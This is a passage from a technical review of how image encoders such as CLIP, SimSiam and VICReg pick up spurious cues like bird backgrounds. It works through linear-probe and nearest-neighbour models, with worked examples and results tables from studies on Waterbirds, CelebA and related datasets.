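The model uses the spectral contrastive loss, a version of the view-matching objective whose exact solution is known. Training fits a matrix $F$, whose rows are the embeddings, so that $FF^\top$ is as close as possible to $A$. The columns of the best $F$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

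| Eigenvector | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | nothing | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ |
| $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | land from water backgrounds | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
| $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | landbirds from waterbirds | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ |
| $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ | matching from mismatched backgrounds | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ |

An embedding with three coordinates drops the last eigenvector, which has the smallest eigenvalue. Up to a common factor, the background coordinate is then $\pm\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$ and the class coordinate is $\pm\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$. The background coordinate is larger whenever $\alpha > \beta$, which means that augmentation makes two birds on the same background easier to confuse than two backgrounds with the same bird. This happens even though bird and background are uncorrelated in the data, since all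 four groups are equally large.

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier built on such embeddings will separate images by background. This doesn't follow for a classifier trained on labelled examples of all four groups, because only the class coordinate tells waterbirds from landbirds. The boundary with the widest margin therefore ignores the background, however large its coordinate is. In the model, though, an embedding can still lose information about the class. If it had only two coordinates, it would keep the first two eigenvectors and drop the class. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but they also have to represent far more than two features.

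Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings to tell apart each pair of groups in real datasets, and used the error rate on augmented images as a proxy for connectivity. On Waterbirds it was 25.3% for pairs with the same background, 11.2% for pairs with the same class and 7.8% for pairs that differed in both. A classifier trained to tell a group from itself would be wrong half the time, so setting $\rho = 50$ gives a rough idea of the effect. The background coordinate would then be $\sqrt{56.3/28.1}$, or about 1.4, times the class coordinate.

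These error rates may overstate the role of augmentation. Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP names scenes more reliably than it tells waterbirds from landbirds, so a classifier on its embeddings might confuse birds on the same background even without augmentation. Measuring the same classifiers' errors on unaltered images would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a balanced probe still showed gaps

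If a linear probe is trained on equal numbers of images from every group, the cue is not correlated with the label in its training data, so any reliance on the cue should come from the embedding. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with SimSiam, a self-supervised method that matches views of the same image. They trained encoders from random weights on the original datasets, where cue and class are correlated. They then froze the encoders and fitted probes to balanced subsets. The table lists their estimates of connectivity alongside the accuracy of probes fitted with a standard (L2) penalty on large weights.

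| Dataset | Class | Cue | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 10.4% | 3.7% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | digit | colour | 31.6% | 8.3% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 16.3% | 13.6% | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| Waterbirds | bird type | background | 25.3% | 11.2% | 50.5% | 47.2% |

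The gap was largest on a fifth dataset, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines as the cue, where accuracy was 73.4% on average and 49.0% on the worst group. Hamidieh and colleagues contrast these results with earlier findings for supervised encoders, where retraining the last layer on balanced data often does improve worst-group accuracy. They attribute the gaps to pretraining, which did not make the core feature linearly separable. For instance, an encoder that has seen few blond men may represent blond hair in a way that lets a probe detect it mainly in women, and reweighting the probe's training data cannot fully fix that.

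However, the size of the gaps doesn't follow connectivity. The coloured digits have the highest ratio of spurious to invariant connectivity, 3.8, but the smallest gap. On MetaShift the ratio is only 1.2, and the gap is nearly 11 points. Some of the gap comes from how the probe is fitted. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 66.1%, and the gap was twice as large. Even a classifier that ignored the cue would have a worst-group accuracy somewhat below its average, because some groups are harder than others.

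The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about reliance on backgrounds, because an average of 50.5% is no better than guessing. The encoder was trained from scratch on 4,795 pictures and, unsurprisingly, learned almost nothing about birds that a linear probe could use. In contrast, Darbinyan and colleagues used large pretrained encoders and could predict both bird type and background well from the embeddings.

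Hamidieh and colleagues also tried removing the correlation from the pretraining data. They either discarded images from the larger groups or repeated images from the smaller ones until all groups were the same size.

| Change in worst-group accuracy (points) | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | CIFAR-10 with lines | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding images | +0.3 | −10.6 | +3.9 | −14.4 | +0.5 |
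| Repeating images | +4.1 | −5.3 | +2.7 | −19.4 | −0.3 |

Neither method helped consistently. This fits the idea that a view-matching encoder retains a background because it helps to match crops, whether or not it is correlated with the class. But balancing also has side effects that could hide a benefit. On Waterbirds, reducing every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 images, and repeating the smallest group to match the largest shows each of its 56 images about 60 times. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about correlation than the recompression of ImageNet, which kept every image.

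### Objects recalled from their backgrounds

Matching crops can also tie a particular background to a particular object. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* that a patch of background from a training image could reveal which object stood next to it. They call this déjà vu memorisation. In one case, a patch of plain water was enough to identify a dam.

An encoder may link a background to an object because it memorised that image or because the two are generally correlated, as water makes some objects more likely than others in any photograph. To separate these explanations, Meehan and colleagues trained two encoders on different parts of ImageNet. They took an image that only the first encoder was trained on and cut out the largest region that didn't overlap the object's bounding box. They embedded this crop with each encoder and let its 100 nearest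 neighbours in a separate labelled collection vote on the object's class. If the vote was correct only with the first encoder, they counted the image as memorised, and if it was correct with both, they attributed the answer to correlation.

Meehan and colleagues studied VICReg, a self-supervised method, most closely. On the 1% of crops where the neighbours agreed most, the vote was right nearly 95% of the time. After 1,000 passes through the data, the first encoder was right and the second wrong on more than 15% of the images, while the reverse was true of fewer than 5%. Since the second figure must be due to chance, they estimate that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training images. They also compared the two encoders' accuracy on the 20% of crops with the most confident votes. The difference grew from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000, but hardly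 changed between training sets of 100,000 and 500,000 images. It was more than 30 points for VICReg and Barlow Twins, but only 8 for BYOL and 9 for a network trained on labels.

These figures overstate the effect on the embeddings that practitioners use. They come from the output of the projector, a small extra network that such methods place on top of the encoder during training and that developers usually discard afterwards. Memorisation was close to zero in the output of VICReg's encoder. In SimCLR, it was about as strong in the encoder as in the projector, though SimCLR's projector had memorised much less than VICReg's.

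Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri later adapted the test to CLIP-type encoders in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (2024). They used the caption of a training image to retrieve similar pictures from a separate collection, then checked whether these shared objects with the training image that the caption and general correlations could not explain. They found significant memorisation in encoders trained on as many as 50 million image-text pairs. Randomly masking words in the captions during training reduced it considerably.

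Both tests require training a second encoder, which is impractical for the largest models. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, 2025) replaced the second encoder with a simpler classifier that learns to predict the object from the background crop. This let them test publicly released encoders, which memorised some images but generally fewer than similar models trained on subsets of the data.

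Memorisation is probably a minor source of spurious cues in practice, because it affects only images the encoder was trained on, and a classifier's users mostly supply new ones. The images on which both encoders were right matter more. An encoder that had never seen the photograph still placed its bare background near pictures of the correct object, so the general association between scene and object was enough to determine the nearest neighbours.

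## How does a linear classifier turn an encoded cue into a group gap?

A linear classifier scores an image by taking a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates. If the background predicts the class in the training images, giving it some weight lowers the training loss. The same weight pushes the score toward the wrong class when an image's background is typical of another class. A model with only two coordinates can show how large the resulting gap between groups can be.

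### The two-feature example

Let the class $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, with both equally common. Let the background $a$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and suppose that $a = y$ in 95% of images. The embedding has a core coordinate and a spurious coordinate,

$$x_c = y + \varepsilon_c, \qquad x_s = 2a + \varepsilon_s,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. Changing the background therefore moves the embedding twice as far as changing the bird.

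Linear discriminant analysis is a classical way to fit a linear classifier. When the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, as here, it weights each one by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. The core coordinate has mean $y$ and variance 1. The average of $a$ within a class is $(0.95 - 0.05)y = 0.9y$, so the spurious coordinate has mean $1.8y$. Its variance is 1 from the noise plus $4(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.76$ from the exceptions. Up to a common factor, the weights are

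$$w_c = 1, \qquad w_s = \frac{1.8}{1.76} \approx 1.02.$$

The classifier predicts a waterbird when $x_c + 1.02\,x_s$ is positive. This score averages $1 + 2.05 = 3.05$ for a waterbird on water and $1 - 2.05 = -1.05$ for a waterbird on land. The score's noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 1.02^2} = 1.43$. Accuracy is therefore $\Phi(3.05/1.43) = 98.3\%$ on matching backgrounds and $\Phi(-1.05/1.43) = 23.2\%$ on mismatched ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Average accuracy is 94.6%, so the group gap, which is average accuracy minus accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, is 71 points.

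Repeating the calculation with other rates of agreement shows what the correlation contributes. The core weight is 1 in every row.

| Images with a matching background | Spurious weight | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, mismatched | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 0.34 | 94.4% | 62.1% | 87.9% |
| 90% | 0.66 | 97.3% | 39.7% | 91.6% |
| 95% | 1.02 | 98.3% | 23.2% | 94.6% |
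| 99% | 1.69 | 98.7% | 11.3% | 97.8% |

When backgrounds are balanced, the classifier gives the spurious coordinate zero weight and every group gets the same accuracy, although the embedding still encodes the background. An attribute probe that uses only the spurious coordinate would be right 97.7% of the time in every row. At 80% agreement, using the background raises average accuracy by about 4 points but lowers accuracy on mismatched images by 22 points.

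Better weights would not remove the gap. The most accurate classifier possible for the 95% data computes the exact odds of each class, and the background can change those odds by a factor of at most 19. This classifier gets 95.1% accuracy on average but only 36% on mismatched backgrounds. Any method that aims only for average accuracy on such data will therefore tend to produce a large gap.

The same calculation works with many coordinates if the embeddings of every group are normally distributed around the group's mean with a shared covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of the two classes on the same background, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the difference between the two backgrounds for the same class. In the symmetric case, the error on mismatched images is

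$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}} - w\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right).$$

Park, Kim and colleagues write worst-group error in this form in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). A classifier does worse than guessing on images whose bird and background are mismatched when its weights respond more to a change of background than to a change of bird.

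### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-feature example, the classifier gets most of the exceptions wrong even in training. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a linear classifier can often fit every training image, including the exceptions. It can do this by using the background for the majority and fitting the few exceptions individually, so fitting every image doesn't force it to use the bird.

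When the training data are separable in this way, many classifiers make no training errors. Logistic regression with a vanishing penalty picks out the one with the largest margin, and so does gradient descent if it runs for long enough. This max-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

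Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed which solution this is in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Their model has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many pure noise coordinates. With enough noise coordinates, the noise vectors of different images are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one image's noise vector to $w$ then changes that image's score but hardly changes the others, which amounts to memorising the image.

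Memorising makes $w$ longer. If each noise vector has squared length $\sigma^2$, shifting one image's score by $m$ adds $m^2/\sigma^2$ to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are exceptions, the spurious background coordinate has no noise, and the core coordinate has unit noise. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the background gives 950 images the required score and must shift the other 50 by 2, which adds $200/\sigma^2$ in total. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the core coordinate leaves half of all images short by varying amounts, and making up the shortfalls adds about $500/\sigma^2$. The best choice of core weight lowers this only to about $460/\sigma^2$. Using the background adds less because so few images contradict it. With 500 exceptions, it would add $2{,}000/\sigma^2$, more than using the core coordinate.

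The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues also covers mixtures of these two strategies, but only under strict conditions. There must be at least 100 exceptions, and they can make up at most one image in 2,001, so the theorem requires at least 200,100 images. The core coordinate must have a noise variance of at least 1, the spurious coordinate must have almost no noise, and the noise vectors must not be too long. Under these conditions, if there are enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. Without noise coordinates, a classifier trained on unlimited data with extra weight on the rare groups has a worst-group error below one quarter.

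Waterbirds, where 5% of images are exceptions, is far outside these conditions. But simulations show the same pattern at less extreme settings. With 3,000 images, 10% exceptions and core features much noisier than the spurious ones, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, for a model too small to fit all the data. The error levelled off at about 55% for very large models. When the groups were balanced, the large models did better than the small ones.

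For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed embeddings from a frozen ResNet-18 through random projections to vary the number of features. They then trained a logistic regression that gave each group equal total weight. With 90 features, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower.

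The equal weighting didn't protect the large models because it doesn't change the max-margin solution. That solution must give every training image a score of at least 1, and multiplying an image's loss by ten leaves this condition unchanged. Discarding images from the larger groups does change the solution, because it removes the conditions that made a classifier need larger weights to use the core feature.

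### When the core feature is perfectly reliable

So far the core coordinate has been noisy, so the background either added information or saved memorisation. A bird's shape, however, should determine its class completely. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers would still use a spurious cue. They studied tasks with five simplifying properties:

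- the core features determine the class without error;
- their distribution is the same in training and use;
- the cue is independent of the core features within each class;
- the cue takes only two values in training, $+B$ and $-B$;
- the core features and the cue occupy separate coordinates.

The simplest such task has $x_c = y$ and $x_s = \pm B$, so all the data lie on four points. The max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight in this task, even when very few examples have a cue that disagrees with the label, so correlation alone is not enough to make this classifier use a cue.

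Real images of one class do not all lie at one point. On handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the shortest weight vector that separates the classes gets longer as the training set grows, probably because larger sets contain more difficult examples. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the length needed to separate all images using core features alone, and $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ the length needed for the exceptions alone. There are few exceptions, so their ratio $r = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ is well below 1. A classifier can then shorten its weight vector by using the cue for the majority and core features for the exceptions. They call this imbalance geometric skew and prove that, for $B = 1$, the max-margin classifier's weight on the cue satisfies

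$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

Reversing the cue lowers an image's score by $2w_s$. An image with the minimum score of 1 is misclassified if $w_s$ exceeds 0.5, which the lower bound guarantees when $r$ is below 1/16. At $r = 0.9$, the upper bound limits $w_s$ to 0.11. For $r$ between about a quarter and a half, the bounds give little information about $w_s$.

Even without geometric skew, training that stops after a finite time leaves some weight on the cue. The four-point task shows why. Let a fraction $p$ of images match, set $B = 1$, and run gradient descent in very small steps from zero weights on the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss late in training. After time $t$, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights satisfy

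$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln\!\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

With $p = 0.95$, the cue's weight is 84% of the core weight at $t = 1$, 37% at $t = 100$ and 11% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The ratio falls slowly because the cue's weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln 19 \approx 1.47$ while the core weight grows only with the logarithm of time. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching $t = 100$ already takes 100,000 steps.

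Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. They prove that, for any task with the five properties and no geometric skew, the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$. It falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they copied the majority images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies did not change the geometry, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue.

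In the four-point task, every image stays on the correct side of the decision boundary. The leftover weight causes errors when the core feature is weak, such as in images where the bird is small or half hidden.

### Penalties, early stopping and scale

Practitioners usually train a linear probe with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. The penalty favours coordinates with large values, because a small weight on them has a large effect. In the two-feature example, a least-squares fit with penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives

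$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} = \frac{1.8\,(1+\lambda)}{1.76+\lambda}.$$

The ratio is 1.02 without a penalty and approaches 1.8 as the penalty grows. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds falls from 23% to 10%, while average accuracy falls only from 94.6% to 94.3%. Stopping training early has much the same effect, because gradient descent from zero starts in the direction of the average of $y\,x$, which is $(1, 1.8)$, and only later moves towards $(1, 1.02)$.

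In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a related result for many dimensions. They assume normally distributed features and a label that depends linearly on the core features, plus some noise. With ample data and no penalty, the regression on average learns no dependence on the cue. Adding a penalty makes it rely on the cue, and this reliance is still increasing with the penalty at the value that minimises the ordinary test loss. A developer who tunes the penalty on data with the usual correlation will therefore get a model that relies on the cue to some extent. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a model with many random features behaves like a linear one with an additional penalty.

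The effect of scale is general. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the penalty in terms of the directions in which the embeddings vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, then

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

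A linear classifier can use a high-variance direction with only a small weight, so a penalty on the sum of squared weights favours such directions. The max-margin problem minimises the same sum, so the preference remains even as the penalty shrinks to zero. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling all directions to unit variance before training. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on a language task where the cue was the presence of a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along high-variance directions. They trained their encoders further on each benchmark before fitting the linear classifiers, so the gains may differ for frozen pretrained embeddings.

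There is some evidence that backgrounds lie along high-variance directions in frozen embeddings. Darbinyan and colleagues reduced embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to the 20 directions with the most variance. On Waterbirds, a linear probe on these directions had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%, compared with 60.2% for a probe on the full embedding. Average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower.

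Whitening can't help when the cue actually predicts the label. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same predictions however the coordinates are rescaled, so its spurious weight of 1.02 in the two-feature example comes from the noise in the core coordinate and the 95% correlation, not from scale.

A stronger penalty can also reduce the gap. Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss and found that a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error in models large enough to memorise the training set, though it raised average error somewhat. A penalty that prevents the model from fitting every image restores the influence of the extra weights. Without those weights, a penalty mainly makes the classifier rely on whichever feature has the larger scale.

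### Measurements on frozen embeddings

Zhang and Ré first measured these gaps on frozen CLIP embeddings. They compared zero-shot classification, an ordinary linear probe and an adapter, a small network with one hidden layer that transforms the embedding before it is compared with the text embeddings of the class names. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two datasets in which the groups don't depend on a spurious cue. In Living-17, the groups are kinds of animal within a broader class, such as gibbons and gorillas among apes. CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of images from the same ten classes, and each collection is a group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

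| Encoder and classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 51.3 / 77.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 72.0 / 93.2 |
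| CLIP ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 87.5 / 96.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 | 82.7 / 98.2 | 87.0 / 96.9 |

With ResNet-50 embeddings, training a probe on Waterbirds raised average accuracy by 1.3 points but cut worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%. On CelebA, average accuracy rose by 12.8 points, while worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 11.9%. On Living-17, both accuracies improved, and the gap between them shrank from 80.7 points to 37.5.

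Zhang and Ré relate the contrast to group sizes, which are nearly equal in Living-17, at 1,009 to 1,076 images, but very unequal among the blond people in CelebA. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also helped on CIFAR-10.02, where one collection supplies about nine times as many images as the other. The two-feature example suggests that how well the cue predicts the class matters more. Both CIFAR-10.02 collections contain all ten classes, so the collection probably does little to predict the class, and a probe gains little by using it. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour well. By the counts that Holstege and colleagues list, 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

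The gaps in the table come from class imbalance as well as reliance on the cue. In those counts, blond people make up only 15% of the training images, so a probe trained without correction has an offset that favours dark hair for everyone. This offset and the weight on gender both make the probe more likely to misclassify blond men. Waterbirds on land are similarly affected by the offset and the weight on background, since waterbirds are the rarer class.

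The 7.9% is probably not typical of linear probes. The adapter reached 60.8% on the same embeddings, so they contained much of the information needed, and a probe on the ViT-L/14 embeddings reached 65.9%, far above its zero-shot result. Short training may be one cause. Zhang and Ré used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 for at most 100 passes through the data, which is about 3,800 steps on Waterbirds. How far the weights move in those steps depends on the scale of the embeddings, so two encoders could give different results for reasons unrelated to what they encode. Zhang and Ré kept the version of each probe with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the choice of stopping point doesn't explain the low figure.

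The averages in the table probably weight each group by its share of the training set, because unweighted accuracy over the Waterbirds test images could not reach 93.5% when one group's accuracy is 7.9%.

Zaazou and Thomas tested zero-shot classification on Waterbirds with a version of CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the public LAION data. It scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group, while the newer SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Zhang and Ré had earlier reported 88.1% and 34.0% for CLIP ViT-B/16. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy for CLIP is therefore 23 points in Zaazou and Thomas's study and 54 in Zhang and Ré's, but these gaps are hard to compare because the studies used different prompts and probably different averages. The worst-group figures are easier to compare, and even the higher ones are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A zero-shot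 classifier isn't trained on Waterbirds, so its errors can't come from the correlation in that training set. They may come from the encoder's own training data, where captions that mention waterbirds presumably often accompany pictures of water.

Darbinyan and colleagues provide the clearest test of how the training set affects a trained probe. They fitted probes to frozen ResNet-50 embeddings without a penalty, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that converges much faster than ordinary gradient descent. The probe trained on the usual Waterbirds images scored 83.1% on average and 60.2% on the worst group. They note that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find quite different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy, so the 60.2% also depends on the training method.

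They then split the balanced test set into five parts and repeatedly trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth. The training sets were about as large as before, but background and class were no longer correlated. Average accuracy rose to 92.3% and worst-group accuracy to 82.9%, which reduced the gap between them from 23 points to 9. Some of the improvement may come from having several hundred waterbirds on land in the training set instead of 56. But the encoder was the same in both cases, so most of the original gap came from the images used to train the probe.

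## How do spurious cues decide which neighbours are nearest?

A kNN classifier has no trained weights, so it can't learn to rely on a spurious cue, as a linear probe does, or to ignore one. Whether a cue changes its prediction depends on how far the cue moves an embedding compared with how far the core feature moves it, and on how many labelled images of each group lie nearby.

Despite the lack of training, kNN is sometimes more accurate than a linear probe. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, found it ahead on ImageNet, at 77.3% to 75.7%, with the embeddings of a base-sized vision transformer trained on labels. They ranked neighbours by the Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, while Caron and colleagues used cosine similarity. The two rankings are identical, because for vectors of length 1

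$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,s(u,v).$$

### Distances in the two-feature example

The squared distance between two embeddings is a sum over their coordinates,

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = \sum_j (z_j - z'_j)^2 .$$

Every coordinate counts in full, because kNN has no weights that training could reduce.

In the two-feature example without noise, a waterbird on land lies at $(1, -2)$, where the first coordinate represents the bird and the second the background. The table gives its distance and cosine similarity to labelled images from each group.

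| Labelled image | Position | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −2) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.6 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 2) | 4.5 | −1 |

If the labelled set contains no waterbirds on land, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land are all landbirds, so the vote is wrong. The waterbirds on water are twice as far away, and adding more of them doesn't reduce that distance.

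Real embeddings also vary in hundreds of other directions, such as the bird's posture and the light, and this variation adds to every distance. With 100 further coordinates of unit noise, the squared distances from one query to the labelled images of a single group would have a standard deviation of roughly 25, while a difference in background adds only 16. The background then makes some images more likely to be among the nearest neighbours but doesn't fully determine which ones are.

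A cue that barely moves the embedding has little effect on kNN, even if a linear probe would use it heavily. Suppose the spurious coordinate, including its noise, shrinks to a tenth of its size. A change of background then moves the embedding by 0.4, while a change of bird still moves it by 2, so the neighbours depend mostly on the bird unless the labelled images are packed very closely. An unpenalised linear discriminant gives the shrunken coordinate ten times the weight and keeps its 71-point group gap.

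Rescaling the embeddings can therefore change kNN predictions considerably. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening only on linear probes, but its effect on distances can be calculated for the two-feature example. With unit noise and 95% of backgrounds matching the class, whitening reduces the distance between classes on the same background from 2 to 1.72, and the distance between backgrounds for the same class from 4 to 2.18. Changing the background still moves the embedding further than changing the class does, but 1.27 times as far instead of twice as far. In real embeddings, whitening can also greatly enlarge directions that carry little information, as Holstege and colleagues point out, and kNN would give those directions full weight.

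### How a rare group gets outvoted

The Waterbirds dataset contains only 56 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 3,498 of landbirds on land. Without noise, this imbalance would hardly matter, because the 56 would be the closest images to any new waterbird on land and would win a simple majority vote as long as $k$ was below 112.

Noise makes the groups overlap. The centre of the waterbirds on land is 2 units from the centre of the landbirds on land, so the density of landbirds at the waterbirds' centre is $e^{-2^2/2}$, or 13.5%, of its peak. But 13.5% of the 3,498 landbirds on land is 473, so landbirds still outnumber waterbirds there by more than 8 to 1. About two of the 20 nearest neighbours of a typical waterbird on land would be waterbirds.

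With enough labelled images, a majority vote among close neighbours picks whichever class is more common at the query point. The next table applies this rule to the two-feature example with unit noise, first with the group sizes of Waterbirds and then with equal groups.

| Group | Labelled images | Accuracy, Waterbirds group sizes | Accuracy, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 84% |
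| Landbirds on water | 184 | 59% | 84% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 18% | 84% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% | 84% |

Weighted by the Waterbirds group sizes, average accuracy is 96%, so the group gap is about 78 points. A large gap can therefore arise even though the classifier was never trained. These figures are not forecasts for a real encoder, whose groups may overlap much less.

Accuracy on rare groups also depends on $k$. A single nearest neighbour would be right for about 24% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 18% for the majority vote, because one neighbour occasionally comes from the rare group while a majority rarely does. Researchers usually choose the $k$ that gives the best average accuracy, which may not be the best $k$ for a rare group. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, for instance, tries values from 5 to 100 on ImageNet and keeps the best.

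Weighting votes by similarity helps the rare group if its members are clearly more similar to the query. At the usual temperature of 0.07, a difference of 0.29 in cosine similarity multiplies a vote by about 62. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by the same ratio, so if every labelled bird on land voted, the waterbirds would need to be roughly 0.29 more similar to the query than the landbirds to win.

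### What rebalancing repairs

When the groups are the same size, the nearest-neighbour classifier is 84% accurate in every group, the same as a linear classifier that gives the background no weight. The distances between the groups haven't changed, so the neighbours of a waterbird on land still come mostly from pictures with land backgrounds. But these pictures now include as many waterbirds as landbirds, so the vote depends on the bird.

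One way to rebalance is to discard images until every group has 56. Another is to keep them all and weight each neighbour's vote in inverse proportion to the size of its group. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, so a single one among 20 neighbours outvotes 19 landbirds on land. A waterbird on land at the centre of its group has an 89% chance of having at least one other waterbird on land among its nearest 20. But a typical landbird on land has a 4% chance of having one too, and is then misclassified. Both methods require someone to label the backgrounds.

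Neither method adds pictures that the labelled set lacks. *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 paper on training without group labels, lists 17 kinds of bird in the waterbird class. The 56 waterbirds on land therefore average about three per kind, and some kinds may have none. If no labelled picture shows a pelican on land, a new pelican on land has to be matched with pelicans on water, other waterbirds on land or landbirds on land. If the background changes the embedding more than the type of bird does, the landbirds on land are closer than the pelicans on water. The same happens when a new background appears for only one of the classes. Reweighting can't correct this, but a linear probe that ignores the background could still use the pelicans on water.

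### Do photographs from the same type of camera become neighbours?

Ramos and colleagues measured how image processing and camera attributes affect which images are nearest neighbours in 47 frozen encoders (24 CLIP-type, 11 trained on labels and 12 self-supervised).

They first checked what the embeddings encode. They reprocessed ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, with randomly chosen settings and trained a linear attribute probe to predict the setting from the embedding. JPEG compression had six settings, combining three quality levels with two ways of storing colour. Sharpening had three levels, and resizing either kept the image's size, halved its width and height, or doubled them. Some CLIP-type encoders gave over 80% accuracy on these attributes, compared with 17% expected by chance for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method,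 the formula for computing new pixels when an image is resized, was the hardest to predict, but the best encoders were still well above the 25% expected by chance.

Studying camera attributes requires real photographs, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 from the photo-sharing site Flickr, along with the camera data stored in each file. The collection, called FlickrExif, covers January 2000 to August 2024 and includes at most 10 photographs per user per month, so that a few prolific photographers don't dominate the data.

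A probe might predict the camera settings from the content of an image, for example because night photographs tend to use high light sensitivity. To prevent this, the central 90% of each image was covered, which left only a border and reduced ImageNet classification accuracy almost to chance. From the border alone, most CLIP-type encoders could still distinguish smartphones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Self-supervised encoders did much worse.

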